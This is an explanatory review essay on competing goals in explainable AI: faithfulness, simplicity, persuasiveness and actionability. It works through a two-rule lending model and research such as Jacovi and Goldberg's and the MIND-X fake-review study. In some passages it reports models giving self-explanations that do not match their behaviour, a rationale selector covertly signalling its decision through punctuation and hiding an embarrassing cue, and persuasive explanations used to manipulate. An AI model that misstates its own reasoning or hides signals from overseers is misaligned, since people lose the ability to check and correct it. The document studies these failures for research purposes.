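# Conflicting Goals in Explainable AI: Faithfulness, Simplicity, Persuasiveness and Actionability

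## What explanations are asked to do

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. As early as the 1970s, the medical program MYCIN could show which of its rules had led to a diagnosis, because its developers had written those rules by hand. Most AI systems now learn from data instead, and they store what they learn in thousands or billions of numerical settings. Nobody can tell just by reading those numbers why a bank's system turned a customer down.

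The *model* is the part of an AI system that turns an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as a refusal. An *explainer* is a method or program that produces explanations of a model. "Explanation" is harder to define. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) deliberately define it broadly in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They count any evidence, support or reasoning that relates to a system's output or process, so an explanation can be false or baffling.

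Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, think the word's loose meaning is harmful because researchers build explanations that fit some technical definition but are of no use to the person who asked. They imagine a self-driving car that runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the car interpreted its inputs, the passenger needs to know that it swerved to save a life, and a court wants to establish who is responsible for the damage.

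### Kinds of explanation

In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, Liao and Varshney (2021) write that a designer can either choose an interpretable model or choose an opaque one and explain it afterwards. An *interpretable model* is one whose workings people can follow directly, such as a short decision tree, a list of if-then rules or a formula with few terms, so it serves as its own explanation.

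A *post-hoc explanation* comes from a separate method applied after the model is trained. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) find it ironic that people try to explain one complicated system by adding another. The explaining algorithm can also be wrong about the model.

Much post-hoc work relies on a *surrogate*, a simpler model fitted to imitate the one being explained. A surrogate may imitate the whole model or only its behaviour around a single case. LIME, a widely used program, builds a surrogate around a single case. It makes slightly altered copies of the case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results.

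*Feature attribution* gives each input feature a score for its influence on the output. The weights in LIME's formula are such scores. Another common program, SHAP, treats the features as players in a cooperative game and divides the output among them using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing joint winnings.

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been higher. One refusal often has several very different counterfactuals, and the explainer usually reports just one.

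A *self-explanation* is a language model's own account of its answer, written in fluent prose that anyone can read. According to Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) in *From Plausible to Actionable*, the model generates this account by the same process as the answer, without access to any record of how it produced the answer.

### Two senses of accuracy

*Predictive accuracy* is how often the model's outputs are right. *Faithfulness*, which some authors call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does or how the model does it. The distinction is standard, but the labels vary. Phillips and colleagues use "decision accuracy" and "explanation accuracy", while Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, use "predictive" and "descriptive" accuracy.

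An explanation can be faithful to a model that is itself faulty. Gilpin and colleagues mention a heat map over cancer images that highlighted the name of the hospital, because the model had based its diagnosis on where the image was taken. A doctor who judged the heat map by whether it made medical sense would have dismissed the evidence of the fault. A correct diagnosis can also come with an explanation that cites a reason the model did not use.

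To learn about the world from an explanation, people need the explanation to represent the model accurately and the model to represent the world accurately. Martens and colleagues illustrate this with credit, where asking why the system refused a customer is different from asking why the customer is not creditworthy. The two answers can differ because a model may rely on proxies that predict default without causing it.

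### Five goals, and who holds them

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, defined faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and later authors usually cite this definition. They also argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, so it will always fail on some input, and it is more useful to ask whether it is faithful enough for the task.

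Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can observe a model's "reasoning" directly. Researchers rely on proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. For a surrogate, the usual proxy is the share of cases in which it agrees with the model. For feature attribution, testers delete the highest-scoring parts of the input and check whether the output changes.

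Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use a proxy that suits almost any kind of explanation. If an explanation is faithful, it should help an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs. They take a case, find real records that differ from it in at most two features, and ask observers (other language models, in their experiments) to predict the model's output on those neighbours, with and without the explanation. The score is

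(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If observers predict a model's behavior correctly 60% of the time unaided and 70% of the time with the explanation, they have gained 10 points out of a possible 40, for a score of 0.25. A useless explanation scores zero and a misleading one scores below zero. Across 18 language models, self-explanations scored between 0.11 and 0.37, so they carry information about the models. But between 5% and 15% of them led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped.

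*Simplicity* is how little effort an explanation takes to follow. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) define its opposite, complexity, as cognitive effort in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, but they concede that the formulas in use measure size. Counting features or rules gives only a rough estimate of effort, but it is easy and requires no experiments on people.

*Plausibility* is how far an explanation agrees with what people expect or find reasonable. *Persuasiveness* is how far it moves people to accept the model's output, right or wrong. Many authors use the two terms as synonyms, though they are worth separating. A plausible explanation will often persuade, but so may an empty one. Gilpin and colleagues cite a 1978 finding by the psychologist Ellen Langer that people are satisfied with "placebic" information, which has the grammatical form of a reason but no content.

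Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, made an early distinction between descriptive explanations, which are as faithful as their format allows, and persuasive explanations, which give up some faithfulness to suit the audience. Herman classed simplification as persuasive. On this view, someone who cuts a decision tree from forty levels to ten so that a person can understand it has made it less faithful to the model for the reader's sake. That classification is contestable, since a shorter tree may inform a reader who would only be confused by the full one, but it does show that shortening an explanation is a choice someone makes to suit an audience.

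Persuasion is harmless when the model is right, but a careful designer wants *appropriate reliance*, where people accept the model's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. An explanation can produce appropriate reliance without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although none of the highlights reflect how the model works.

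*Actionability* is how far an explanation lets someone take a useful step. In the older use of the word, that step is something a person affected by a decision can do to get a better result, which the field calls *recourse*. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) extends the word to any decision that people would not have made without the explanation, such as removing bad training data or overriding an output. A list of faulty training records is actionable in this wider sense because an engineer can act on it, even though a loan applicant cannot use it.

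Who wants which goal depends mostly on the job at hand:

- A developer who has to find and repair faults needs faithfulness, and actionability in the engineer's sense. Length is a minor nuisance.
- An auditor checks whether the model obeys the law and the lender's own policies. Faithfulness comes first here too, along with documentation that others would find tedious.
- A decision-maker, such as a doctor or loan officer, has to judge whether to go along with a particular output. Simplicity matters when time is short, and a plausible explanation is easier to weigh against professional experience.
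- An affected person wants to know what to do next, or whether there are grounds to contest the decision. The next step calls for actionability and the challenge for faithfulness.

Persuasive explanations appeal to managers who want staff and customers to accept the system, and Martens and colleagues put acceptance and adoption first in their list of purposes for explanations. The same person can also need different explanations at different times. In Liao and Varshney's example, a doctor wants an overview of a risk model when first learning to use it and the details of one patient's score later on. In practice, explanations long served developers best. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found through interviews that engineers and data scientists were the main users of explanations of single outputs, which they used to check models before release, and that end users seldom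 saw these explanations.

### One refusal, four answers

Suppose a lender's model consists of two rules. It rejects anyone whose debt ratio (debts divided by assets) is above 0.4, and it rejects anyone under 25 with less than two years of account history. Everyone else gets the loan. The model therefore rejects a 23-year-old applicant with one year of history and a debt ratio of 0.35. Few real models are this simple, but because we know all of this one's rules, we can check any explanation against them.

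The faithful answer is "You are under 25 and your account is less than two years old." Neither fact alone would have led to a refusal, but even a careful feature attribution can fail to show that both were needed. If the baseline is a 50-year-old with ten years of account history and the same debt ratio, the Shapley values attribute half the refusal to age and half to account history. A reader who sees two equal scores cannot tell that each factor counts only when the other is present.

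The simple answer is "short history". It is easier to remember, but it wrongly predicts refusal for a 50-year-old with one year of history and the same debts. How much this matters depends on who applies. If nearly all applicants are students, the error will rarely occur.

The actionable answer, "Keep your account open for another year," is good advice because the applicant will get the loan at 24, with two years of history and no new debts, sooner than by waiting to turn 25. The advice omits age, which the applicant doesn't need to know about to plan but which could matter a great deal if they wanted to complain. Martens and colleagues describe a worse omission, in which a bank tells a woman that a higher income, a longer job tenure and a smaller loan would have secured approval, but deliberately withholds that being a man would have done so too.

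The persuasive answer is "low income". The loan officer expects it and signs off on the refusal without concern, but the model never uses income. The applicant may take a second job, reapply and be refused again.

Anyone can run Mayne and colleagues' test on these answers by hand. The table shows four other applicants, what the model does with each, and what a reader of each answer would expect it to do. The applicants have the same income as the first unless stated otherwise, and "short" means under two years.

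| Other applicant | Model's output | Age and history together | "Short history" | "Another year" | "Low income" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 50, one year of history, ratio 0.35 | Approval | Approval | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| Aged 24, two years, ratio 0.35 | Approval | Approval | Approval | Approval | Refusal |
| Aged 23, one year, ratio 0.35, double the income | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal | Approval |
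| Aged 24, two years, ratio 0.45 | Refusal | Approval | Approval | Approval | Refusal |

The faithful answer yields three correct predictions, the simple and actionable answers two each, and the persuasive answer one. The simple and actionable columns are identical because "short history" and "another year" carry the same information about the model, though only "another year" tells the applicant what to do. The faithful answer fails in the last row because it explains only the original refusal, in which the debt rule played no part, rather than the whole model. "Low income" gets that row right by luck, which is a good reason to test explanations on many neighbours rather than a handful.

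Phillips and colleagues identify how to weigh understandability against accuracy as a key disagreement in the field, and several narrower disputes depend on it. People disagree about whether a short explanation must misdescribe a complicated model, and whether a model that people can follow must predict less well. They also disagree about how often convincing explanations mislead users, and whether advice that a refused loan applicant can act on can also be the true reason for the refusal, which the law may require the lender to give. Some hold that designers should choose a *primary goal*, meaning the purpose, user and task that take priority over all others, before they build an explainer.

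## Should an explanation answer first to the model or to its user?

Researchers disagree about whether it is worse for an explanation to misdescribe the model or to be no help to its reader. Some hold that an explanation is above all a description, so it fails if it gets the model wrong, even if people like it. Others hold that explaining is something one person does for another, so even an exact description explains nothing if its reader cannot use it.

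### The case for faithfulness

Herman noticed that researchers usually build explainers to keep explanations small, because size is easy to compute, but then judge the results by asking people. People understand and trust an explanation more readily when it matches what they already believe. If those beliefs are wrong, an explainer will at some point get higher ratings for matching them, even when this makes its explanations less faithful or more complicated.

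The loan officer in the lending example would probably rate "low income" above the true reason. A developer who keeps the better-rated explainer then favors one that shares the officer's mistake, and can't tell this from the ratings. Herman expected the problem to grow with the field. Researchers publish the explainers that score best, others copy them, and nobody knows which habits of human thought produced the scores. The same bias would do less harm in machine translation, where matching human judgment is the goal.

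Herman's remedy splits the work into two steps. The developer first picks a format, such as a decision tree, and fits the tree that best reproduces the model, regardless of readability. This tree might be 40 levels deep, so following a single case means answering up to 40 questions. A program can score the tree's faithfulness without human judges by counting how often it agrees with the model. The developer then cuts away everything below level 10 and scores the tree again. If agreement falls from, say, 97% to 88%, people can judge whether the more readable tree is worth the loss of nine percentage points.

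The full tree is still only an approximation of the model, though it is the best a tree can offer. A search for the best ten-level tree might also find one that agrees with the model more often than the pruned tree. But the two steps record how much agreement is lost by pruning, which can't be seen from a single user rating.

Herman's other proposal adds the user's beliefs to the quantity that the explainer tries to minimise, as an explicit penalty:

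C × Σ (what the user expects − what the explanation predicts)²

Here C measures, from 0 to 1, how firmly users trust their own judgment over the explanation. Developers can then see how much they are adjusting the explanation to suit the user. However, any belief they leave out of the formula will still distort the ratings, and it takes considerable resources to find out what users believe.

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish more sharply between faithfulness and plausibility. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome, because the judge's decision has legal consequences. They therefore want to keep human opinion out of tests of faithfulness. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's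 faithfulness would not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with ones that people have written is no better, because people write down what the model should have considered, and an explainer also has to account for the model's mistakes. Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same standard to interpretable models, which Cynthia Rudin recommends over post-hoc explanations, and argue that the claim that a model explains itself must also be tested.

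In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) asked whose interests a persuasive explanation serves. People explain things to teach, to learn, to assign blame or to justify themselves, and justification is the explainer's aim. Someone who asks why a model made a decision wants to understand it, not to be persuaded to accept it, even if it is right. They argue that when the model is wrong, a system built to persuade turns an innocent mistake into something closer to a deliberate lie.

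Plausibility is nevertheless a popular criterion. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin et al., 2023) cites a review in which 68 of the 181 papers that evaluated explainers numerically used plausibility, more than any other criterion. To measure it, people typically mark the parts of an image or text they consider important, and a program computes how much the explainer's highlights overlap with those marks.

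Jin and colleagues object that the marks show which features a person would use, but an explainer should reveal which ones the model used. A higher overlap may also mean either that the model has learned to rely on the features people use, which is a real improvement, or that the model is unchanged and the explainer's output merely looks more like the human marks. In the second case, the developer has made every explanation more convincing, including those of wrong outputs.

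They support this with a theorem about people who work with a model. Suppose that a person accepts the model's output with a probability that depends on how plausible the explanation is, and otherwise relies on their own judgment. If explanations are just as plausible for wrong outputs as for right ones, the pair can never be more accurate than the better of the two alone. The reason is easiest to see when the person's own accuracy is the same on every case. If the person accepts a share *a* of the outputs, then

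team accuracy = *a* × model's accuracy + (1 − *a*) × person's accuracy,

which is an average of the two and so cannot exceed the higher one. With a model that is right 80% of the time, a person who is right 70% of the time and an acceptance rate of 90%, the team scores 79%. If the person instead accepts 95% of the right outputs and 50% of the wrong ones, the team scores about 86%.

People can also do well by knowing their own limits, which the theorem leaves out. A doctor who is always right on half the cases and right on 40% of the rest could consult the 80%-accurate model only on the hard half and reach 90% accuracy overall, even if the explanations carried no information. Still, an explanation that is equally convincing whether the model is right or wrong does not help the doctor do this. Jin and colleagues want developers to aim for explanations that are more plausible when the model's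 output is better. When they tested 16 explainers on a model that graded brain tumours from scans, the correlation between plausibility and output quality was only about 0.3 to 0.4.

### The case for the user

The opposing view grew out of expert systems, rule-based programs such as MYCIN. The rules they printed were almost automatically faithful explanations, yet users often found them unhelpful. Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981) identified one reason. Translating a program's code into English shows what the program did, but not why that was reasonable. The programmer needed that knowledge only while writing the program and never put it into the code. For example, a medical program might lower the dose of a heart drug whenever a patient's potassium is low, yet contain no record that low potassium makes the drug more dangerous.

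The researchers who set out to fix this still wanted explanations to be faithful. *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) lists faithfulness first among nine requirements. It says the explainer should compose its text from the same knowledge the system reasons with, because prewritten text goes out of date as the program changes. Many of the other requirements concern the conversation: the explainer should answer follow-up questions, try another explanation if the first one fails, and take account of what the user knows and wants. Swartout and Moore's 1993 retrospective on expert systems also lists fidelity first, followed by understandability, enough stored knowledge to answer users' questions, low construction overhead, and efficiency.

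Moore and Paris describe a program that advised programmers on style and planned each explanation around a goal, such as persuading the user to make a change. When it recommended replacing one command with another, it mentioned only the difference that affected how easy the code would be to maintain. The explanation was selective and openly persuasive, but its content came from the system's own knowledge. This is much harder to achieve with a model that learned from data, because it has no readable store of knowledge.

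Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, moved further from the system's own reasoning. They wrote that existing explanations were little more than a trace of detailed steps, which suited the engineers who maintained a system better than the people who used it. Because an effective explanation often has to reorganise the actual line of reasoning, they proposed a separate program to work out how best to support the conclusion. They call explanation "a problem solving activity in its own right" (quoted in the literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, 2019). A mechanic who finds a fault on the fourth guess does something similar by telling the customer only how the symptoms point to it. Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, took the same approach to plans for machining metal parts, without relying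 on the planning system's own trace.

Tim Miller's 2019 survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, connected this tradition to research on how people explain things to one another. Miller found that everyday explanations are selective, contrastive and social. They are selective because people name only one or two of many causes. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, give the example of eating less beef to combat climate change. Most listeners accept methane from cattle as the reason, though land use and deforestation matter too. Explanations are social because speakers leave out what they think the listener already knows. "He wears shorts because he is in Malta" works only for someone who knows that Malta is warm.

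"Contrastive" means that "why this?" usually stands for "why this rather than that?" In an example from Jacovi and Goldberg, "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" explains why he drank rather than going without, but not why he chose water over tea. The same applies to the lender's two-rule model. If the refused 23-year-old asks why a 30-year-old friend with an equally new account got a loan, the answer is age. If the applicant asks about a classmate of the same age whose account is three years old, the answer is account history. Each answer is short and true for its comparison, but someone who forgot the comparison would misunderstand the model.

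Language models appear to have learned some of these habits from human writing. Kunz and Kuhlmann had three people examine GPT-4's answers to 200 instructions. At least two of the three found an explanation in 137 of the answers, and 86 of these contained illustrations such as examples. An example can help a reader follow an answer even if it played no part in how the model produced that answer.

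Some philosophers defend such departures from the model on principle. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), argues that explanations of many machine-learning models cannot fully meet the traditional requirement that an explanation be true. Páez proposes that researchers aim instead for understanding, which a good approximation can provide. Nyrup and Robinson, in *Explanatory Pragmatism* (2022), argue that how explainable a model is depends on the audience and the purpose, because an explanation has to let those people draw the inferences they need for that purpose.

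In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), Fleisher answers the complaint that surrogates merely rationalise a model's outputs because they work differently from the model. He argues that scientists also learn from models they know to be false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, which is wrong for every real gas, but the simplification shows how pressure, volume and temperature depend on each other. On this view, a surrogate that ignores most of a network's detail can reveal a pattern that a complete description would obscure. The comparison also suggests that users need to know where a surrogate stops matching the model. Physicists know that the gas law becomes unreliable at high pressures and low temperatures, but people who read a surrogate's output seldom know its limits.

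### An explainer built from users' own reasoning

Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, turned the user-first view into a design method, which they call MIND-X. A mental model is a person's own working picture of how something operates. The method has six steps:

1. Build or choose the model that makes the decisions.
2. Find out how users themselves reason about the task.
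3. Build an explainer that accounts for the model's outputs in the terms users reason with.
4. State which goals the explanations should serve.
5. Adapt the wording and level of detail to those goals, the audience and the setting.
6. Test the explanations on people against the stated goals.

They tried the method on fake product reviews, with ten university-educated people thinking aloud as they judged genuine and fake reviews. The participants tended to trust short, plain reviews and ones that mentioned both strengths and weaknesses, and they distrusted long, polished or contradictory ones. They also knew that these cues could mislead them. One had taken a clumsy, repetitive review for genuine because they thought nobody would pay for it.

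The researchers wrote the cues into a prompt that told ChatGPT 5.0 to classify a review and then justify its verdict by naming a cue and explaining how people perceive it and why it matters. Another prompt asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language". For this step, ChatGPT received only its earlier output, not the review. Naveed and colleagues state that they were not trying to reproduce the classifier's internal logic.

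For the test, 166 online shoppers compared these texts against highlighted words for six reviews. The highlights came from layer-wise relevance propagation, a feature attribution method that works backwards through a network to score each word. Participants rated the two side by side on a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (text much better). On average, they rated the text better on every measure, with scores of 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust, 1.20 for help with decisions, 1.04 for persuasiveness and 0.83 for mental effort.

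The result shows a clear preference, but several features of the study limit what follows from it. The highlights explained a separate classifier built in earlier work, while ChatGPT justified its own verdicts, so the comparison changed the model as well as the explanation. ChatGPT had also classified all the test reviews correctly, so participants never saw a convincing argument for a wrong verdict. The ratings also barely distinguish one quality from another. Satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99, so participants may have given both ratings based on the same overall impression.

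One understandability question was which explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had measured whether the texts described that decision-making at all. One text called a review unbelievable because the writer reported buying the product for a daughter at Christmas and for a son's birthday. The review was fake, but a parent of two could easily have bought the same thing twice. Such a reason can sound decisive without being a good one, and readers cannot tell from the text whether it influenced the verdict.

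Naveed and colleagues identify a dilemma in their results and participants' comments. Explanations with a demonstrable technical link to the model can strike users as arbitrary, and so reveal how the model works without helping users understand it. Explanations that follow human habits are easy to use and persuasive, but their connection to what the model did is uncertain. The researchers do not think a designer can resolve this by finding a midpoint, because the first kind has to match the system's workings, while the second has to make sense in the situation where a person must judge and act.

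They propose "double accountability" as a solution. An explanation should have *model-fit*, meaning that people can understand and check how the system decided, and *world-fit*, meaning that it ties the decision to evidence they can assess for themselves. A designer might combine written reasons with a few highlights, as several participants suggested. Evaluators would test whether the reasons are consistent with the model, and whether users can see how the evidence supports the decision and challenge the decision when the evidence does not support it. The standard is sensible, but the study tested only how people perceived the explanations.

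### Can faithfulness come first if nobody agrees how to test it?

People who put the user first can point out that those who put the model first have no agreed measure of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg concede this. They found no standard definition in the literature, only a collection of tests that rest on three assumptions, each of which can fail.

Some tests assume that two models with the same outputs must reason in the same way, but one program can multiply by repeated addition and another by looking up the answer in a table. Other tests assume that a model reaches similar outputs on similar inputs by similar reasoning, so an explanation that changes sharply between near-identical cases must be wrong. This assumption fails for the lender's model, which refuses a 24-year-old with one year of history and a debt ratio of 0.40 because of the age-and-history rule, and a 25-year-old with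 the same history and a ratio of 0.41 because of debt. Tests that delete the highest-scoring parts of the input assume that each part contributes independently, which is also untrue of the lender's age-and-history rule.

Jacovi and Goldberg reply that faithfulness is a matter of degree, which researchers could measure separately for each task and kind of input. A method might be reliable enough for classifying film reviews but not for answering questions. Both sides also have to rely on imperfect measurements. The near-identical ratings in the fake-review study show that researchers cannot easily tell whether a user has understood an explanation or merely liked it.

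A more serious difficulty is that an explanation can pass as faithful and still be useless. Jacovi and Goldberg examined systems in which one component selects words from a text and another classifies the text after seeing only those words. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the classifier had nothing else to go on. But the selector can make the decision itself and signal it to the classifier through what it selects, for example commas for one class and full stops for another. To check whether something like this was happening, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate program on only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews, it predicted one system's decision 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This does not prove that the classifier used the positions, but nothing in the design prevented it from doing so.

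The selector can also hide an embarrassing reason for a prediction. In one example, a review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but disappointingly short. The selector classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran", then passes on only "disappointed", which is enough for the classifier to make the same prediction.

Although they strongly advocate faithfulness, they conclude that an explanation has to be faithful in the way its readers take it to be. Their solution reverses the order, so that the model first makes its decision from the full text, the selector then picks out words, and the system checks that the model would reach the same decision from those words alone. This check ensures that the highlights support the decision, and they are no longer presented as everything the model considered.

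### When does a useful explanation become manipulation?

The objection to putting users first is that people can benefit from an explanation that deceives them, as with the random highlights that improved decisions in Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment. Martens and colleagues define a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model, but they warn that this fit can also mislead. A doctor may follow flawed advice simply because the explanation does not conflict with what the doctor already believes. Experiments have since tested how often convincing explanations lead people to accept wrong outputs.

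Pragmatists can answer that their standard already excludes most deception. If an explanation has to support the inferences a person needs, then "low income" fails the standard, because the refused applicant would act on it in vain. Fleisher likewise defends simplifications only when they reveal something real about the model, so neither argument justifies an explanation that is merely comforting.

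This answer works when a false explanation has consequences that the user will notice. It works less well when the model's output happens to be right, because the user makes a good decision for a reason that had nothing to do with the model, and nobody finds out. It also depends on who chooses the purpose. A lender that wants calm customers could count the explanation "low income" as a success if applicants stop complaining. Usefulness protects people from manipulation only if the purpose is their own and someone checks the results. Naveed and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that companies could use language models to manipulate consumers with superficial explanations, and they call for tests of how well people decide and resist manipulation.

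### Where the two sides part

The two camps agree more than their slogans suggest. Neither defends false explanations that harm people, or exact ones that nobody can read. Herman is willing to cut three-quarters of the levels from a decision tree, and Moore and Paris put fidelity first on their list. Jin and colleagues reject plausibility as a goal, but they say explanations should ultimately be useful.

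Specifying what someone wants explained resolves part of the disagreement. A shopper who wants to know whether a review is fake can use ChatGPT's remark that the review contradicts itself, because the shopper can check the review directly, even if the contradiction played no part in how ChatGPT reached its answer. A reviewer whose honest post the platform has deleted wants to know what the classifier responded to, so the same remark is useless to them if the classifier responded to something else. An explanation of the review is misleading when the platform presents it as an explanation of the classifier.

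The remaining disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof when nobody knows how far a helpful explanation departs from the model. Those who put faithfulness first want the designer to measure the departure before anyone relies on the explanation, and they don't count users' approval as evidence. Those who put the user first judge the explanation by whether it helps people understand and act better, and they tolerate the departure until it interferes with either. In the fake-review study, they would count the 166 shoppers' ratings as evidence that the explanation was good, while those who put faithfulness first would count them only as evidence that shoppers liked it.

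## The case for stating the goal before designing the explainer

A third view is that the goals of an explanation can't be ranked in general, because whether an explanation is good depends on what it explains, who it is for, which task it supports, and what counts as success. Designers should specify these before they choose a method, because they determine how faithful, short or actionable the explanation has to be.

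A precise definition does not remove the choice. Ghidini (2024), in *Statistics and explainability*, suggests defining a feature's importance as an average that statisticians can estimate:

importance of a feature = average of *d*(output with the real value, output with an altered value)

Here *d* is any measure of how far two outputs differ. With such a definition, researchers can prove that their estimates approach the true value as data accumulate, and can calculate a margin of error. But Ghidini concedes that statistics cannot determine what an explanation is for.

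The lender's two-rule model shows why the purpose of an explanation matters. Replace an applicant's age with that of a random customer, and let *d* be 1 if the decision changes and 0 if it does not. If nearly all customers are over 25, the new age will almost always turn the 23-year-old's refusal into an approval, so the average of *d* for that applicant is close to 1. The average over all customers is close to 0, because most of them have long account histories. Both numbers are correct, but the first is useful to the applicant and the second to a manager who wonders what drives the refusal rate.

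### Where the idea came from

Tintarev and Masthoff (2007), in *A Survey of Explanations in Recommender Systems*, listed seven aims for explaining recommendations: transparency, scrutability (letting users correct the system), trust, effectiveness (helping users choose well), persuasiveness (getting them to try or buy), efficiency (helping them decide faster) and satisfaction. They warned that it is hard to do well on all seven. A description that persuades someone to watch a film they end up hating is not effective, and a full account of how the system works is transparent but slow to read.

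In *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by how close they come to the real task. In the most demanding kind, researchers watch experts do their actual work, such as loan officers deciding on applications. In a less demanding kind, they give lay people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from the explanation. In the least demanding kind, they compute a score, such as the number of rules, without involving people. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought such scores most appropriate once experiments with people had shown that the type of explanation works.

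Buchholz's *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a philosophical version of the idea. On this account, explanation methods should be judged by how well they serve an end, so the right method depends on the topic, the audience and the goal.

In *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, Biecek and Samek (2024) divided the field into two cultures, BLUE and RED. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) summarises BLUE explanations as concerning responsible models, legal issues, trust and ethics, and RED ones as helping people research data and explore and debug models. Biecek and Samek think researchers have neglected RED methods, and that developers should use them on any kind of model, especially where the stakes are high.

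*Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) assigns RED explanations to developers, compliance officers and auditors, and BLUE ones to members of the public who want to understand or contest a decision. But an applicant who contests a refusal is also questioning the model, so a designer cannot infer an explanation's purpose from the reader's identity alone.

### Methods before objectives

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) give the fullest statement of the goal-first view in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, which appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They argue that researchers built methods before settling what the methods were for or how to tell whether they worked. As a result, findings do not accumulate, because two papers that both improve "explainability" may have improved different things. Their criticism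 applies to methods presented as useful to someone, and they exempt research on the insides of models that aims mainly at scientific understanding. They do not call for a pause on new methods.

They identify four challenges: definitions, properties, evaluation and application. Researchers can start with any of them, but progress on one eventually requires progress on the others.

Even feature attribution has no standard definition, and many methods have settings with no clear meaning. A LIME user must choose how far the altered copies may stray from the original case. Suppose the copies of the refused 23-year-old differ by at most a year in age, six months in account history and 0.04 in debt ratio. The model refuses every copy, so LIME gives every feature a weight of zero. With wider limits, the model approves some copies, and age and account history gain weight. Neither setting can be called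 wrong until someone states what the weights should show. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite counterfactuals as a better example, because people can test whether an explanation gives "the smallest change that would alter the output".

The properties an explanation needs also depend on its use. Faithfulness is usually one of them, though the paper makes an exception for users who only want to know whether to rely on an output. Faithfulness alone is rarely enough. A heat map can correctly highlight a lesion that the radiologist has already found, without helping with the diagnosis or the next step. A regulator's audit may also need explanations that stay stable under small changes, while a developer who is debugging interactively may care more about speed.

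The complaint about evaluation is that researchers optimise scores without checking whether a better score helps anyone. Moshkovitz and colleagues want them to treat each score as a hypothesis to test. A developer who thinks shorter explanations help loan officers catch wrong refusals should first run an experiment with loan officers. Length can then serve as an easily measured proxy, but only if it predicts how many errors the officers catch. The experiment should measure performance on the task, not whether people find the explanation plausible or satisfying.

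Application concerns what the reader can do next. Most methods present information about a model without specifying what anyone may change in response. A developer can alter the training data, but a doctor who wants to impose a safety rule might have no authority to retrain the model.

The paper condenses all this into a five-point checklist for explainability papers:

1. **Definition.** Does the paper say precisely what its explanations should achieve, and for whom? A paper that extracts "human-understandable concepts" without defining a concept fails.
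2. **Falsifiable claims.** Could some experiment refute the main claim?
3. **Faithfulness.** Does the paper test faithfulness in a way that suits its stated objective? A striking picture is not a test.
4. **Application.** Does it describe a concrete real-world use? "Helps trust" is too vague.
5. **Evaluation in context.** Did the researchers test the explanations on the intended users in the intended setting? If they could not, did they use a score that earlier experiments had validated for that task?

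The checklist favors faithfulness over other goals. A lender could set out to reduce complaints with its explanations, then show in a trial with real applicants that they do. Only the checklist's point about faithfulness would rule this out. Moshkovitz and colleagues agree with those who want designers to measure how far an explanation departs from the model, but they let the task determine which other properties matter.

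### Two surveys of the field

As evidence that researchers put methods first, one analysis used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences from 2023 onwards. By the model's count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined explainability. While 56% claimed to test faithfulness, only 11% reported a user study.

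These figures are based on what papers claim, not on what the work achieved. The researchers checked only 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. With so small a sample, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. An error rate of 12% would not overturn the finding that most papers propose methods, but it is slightly larger than the two 11% figures. The share of papers with user studies was similar at every conference, but a constant rate of misreading would also produce that pattern.

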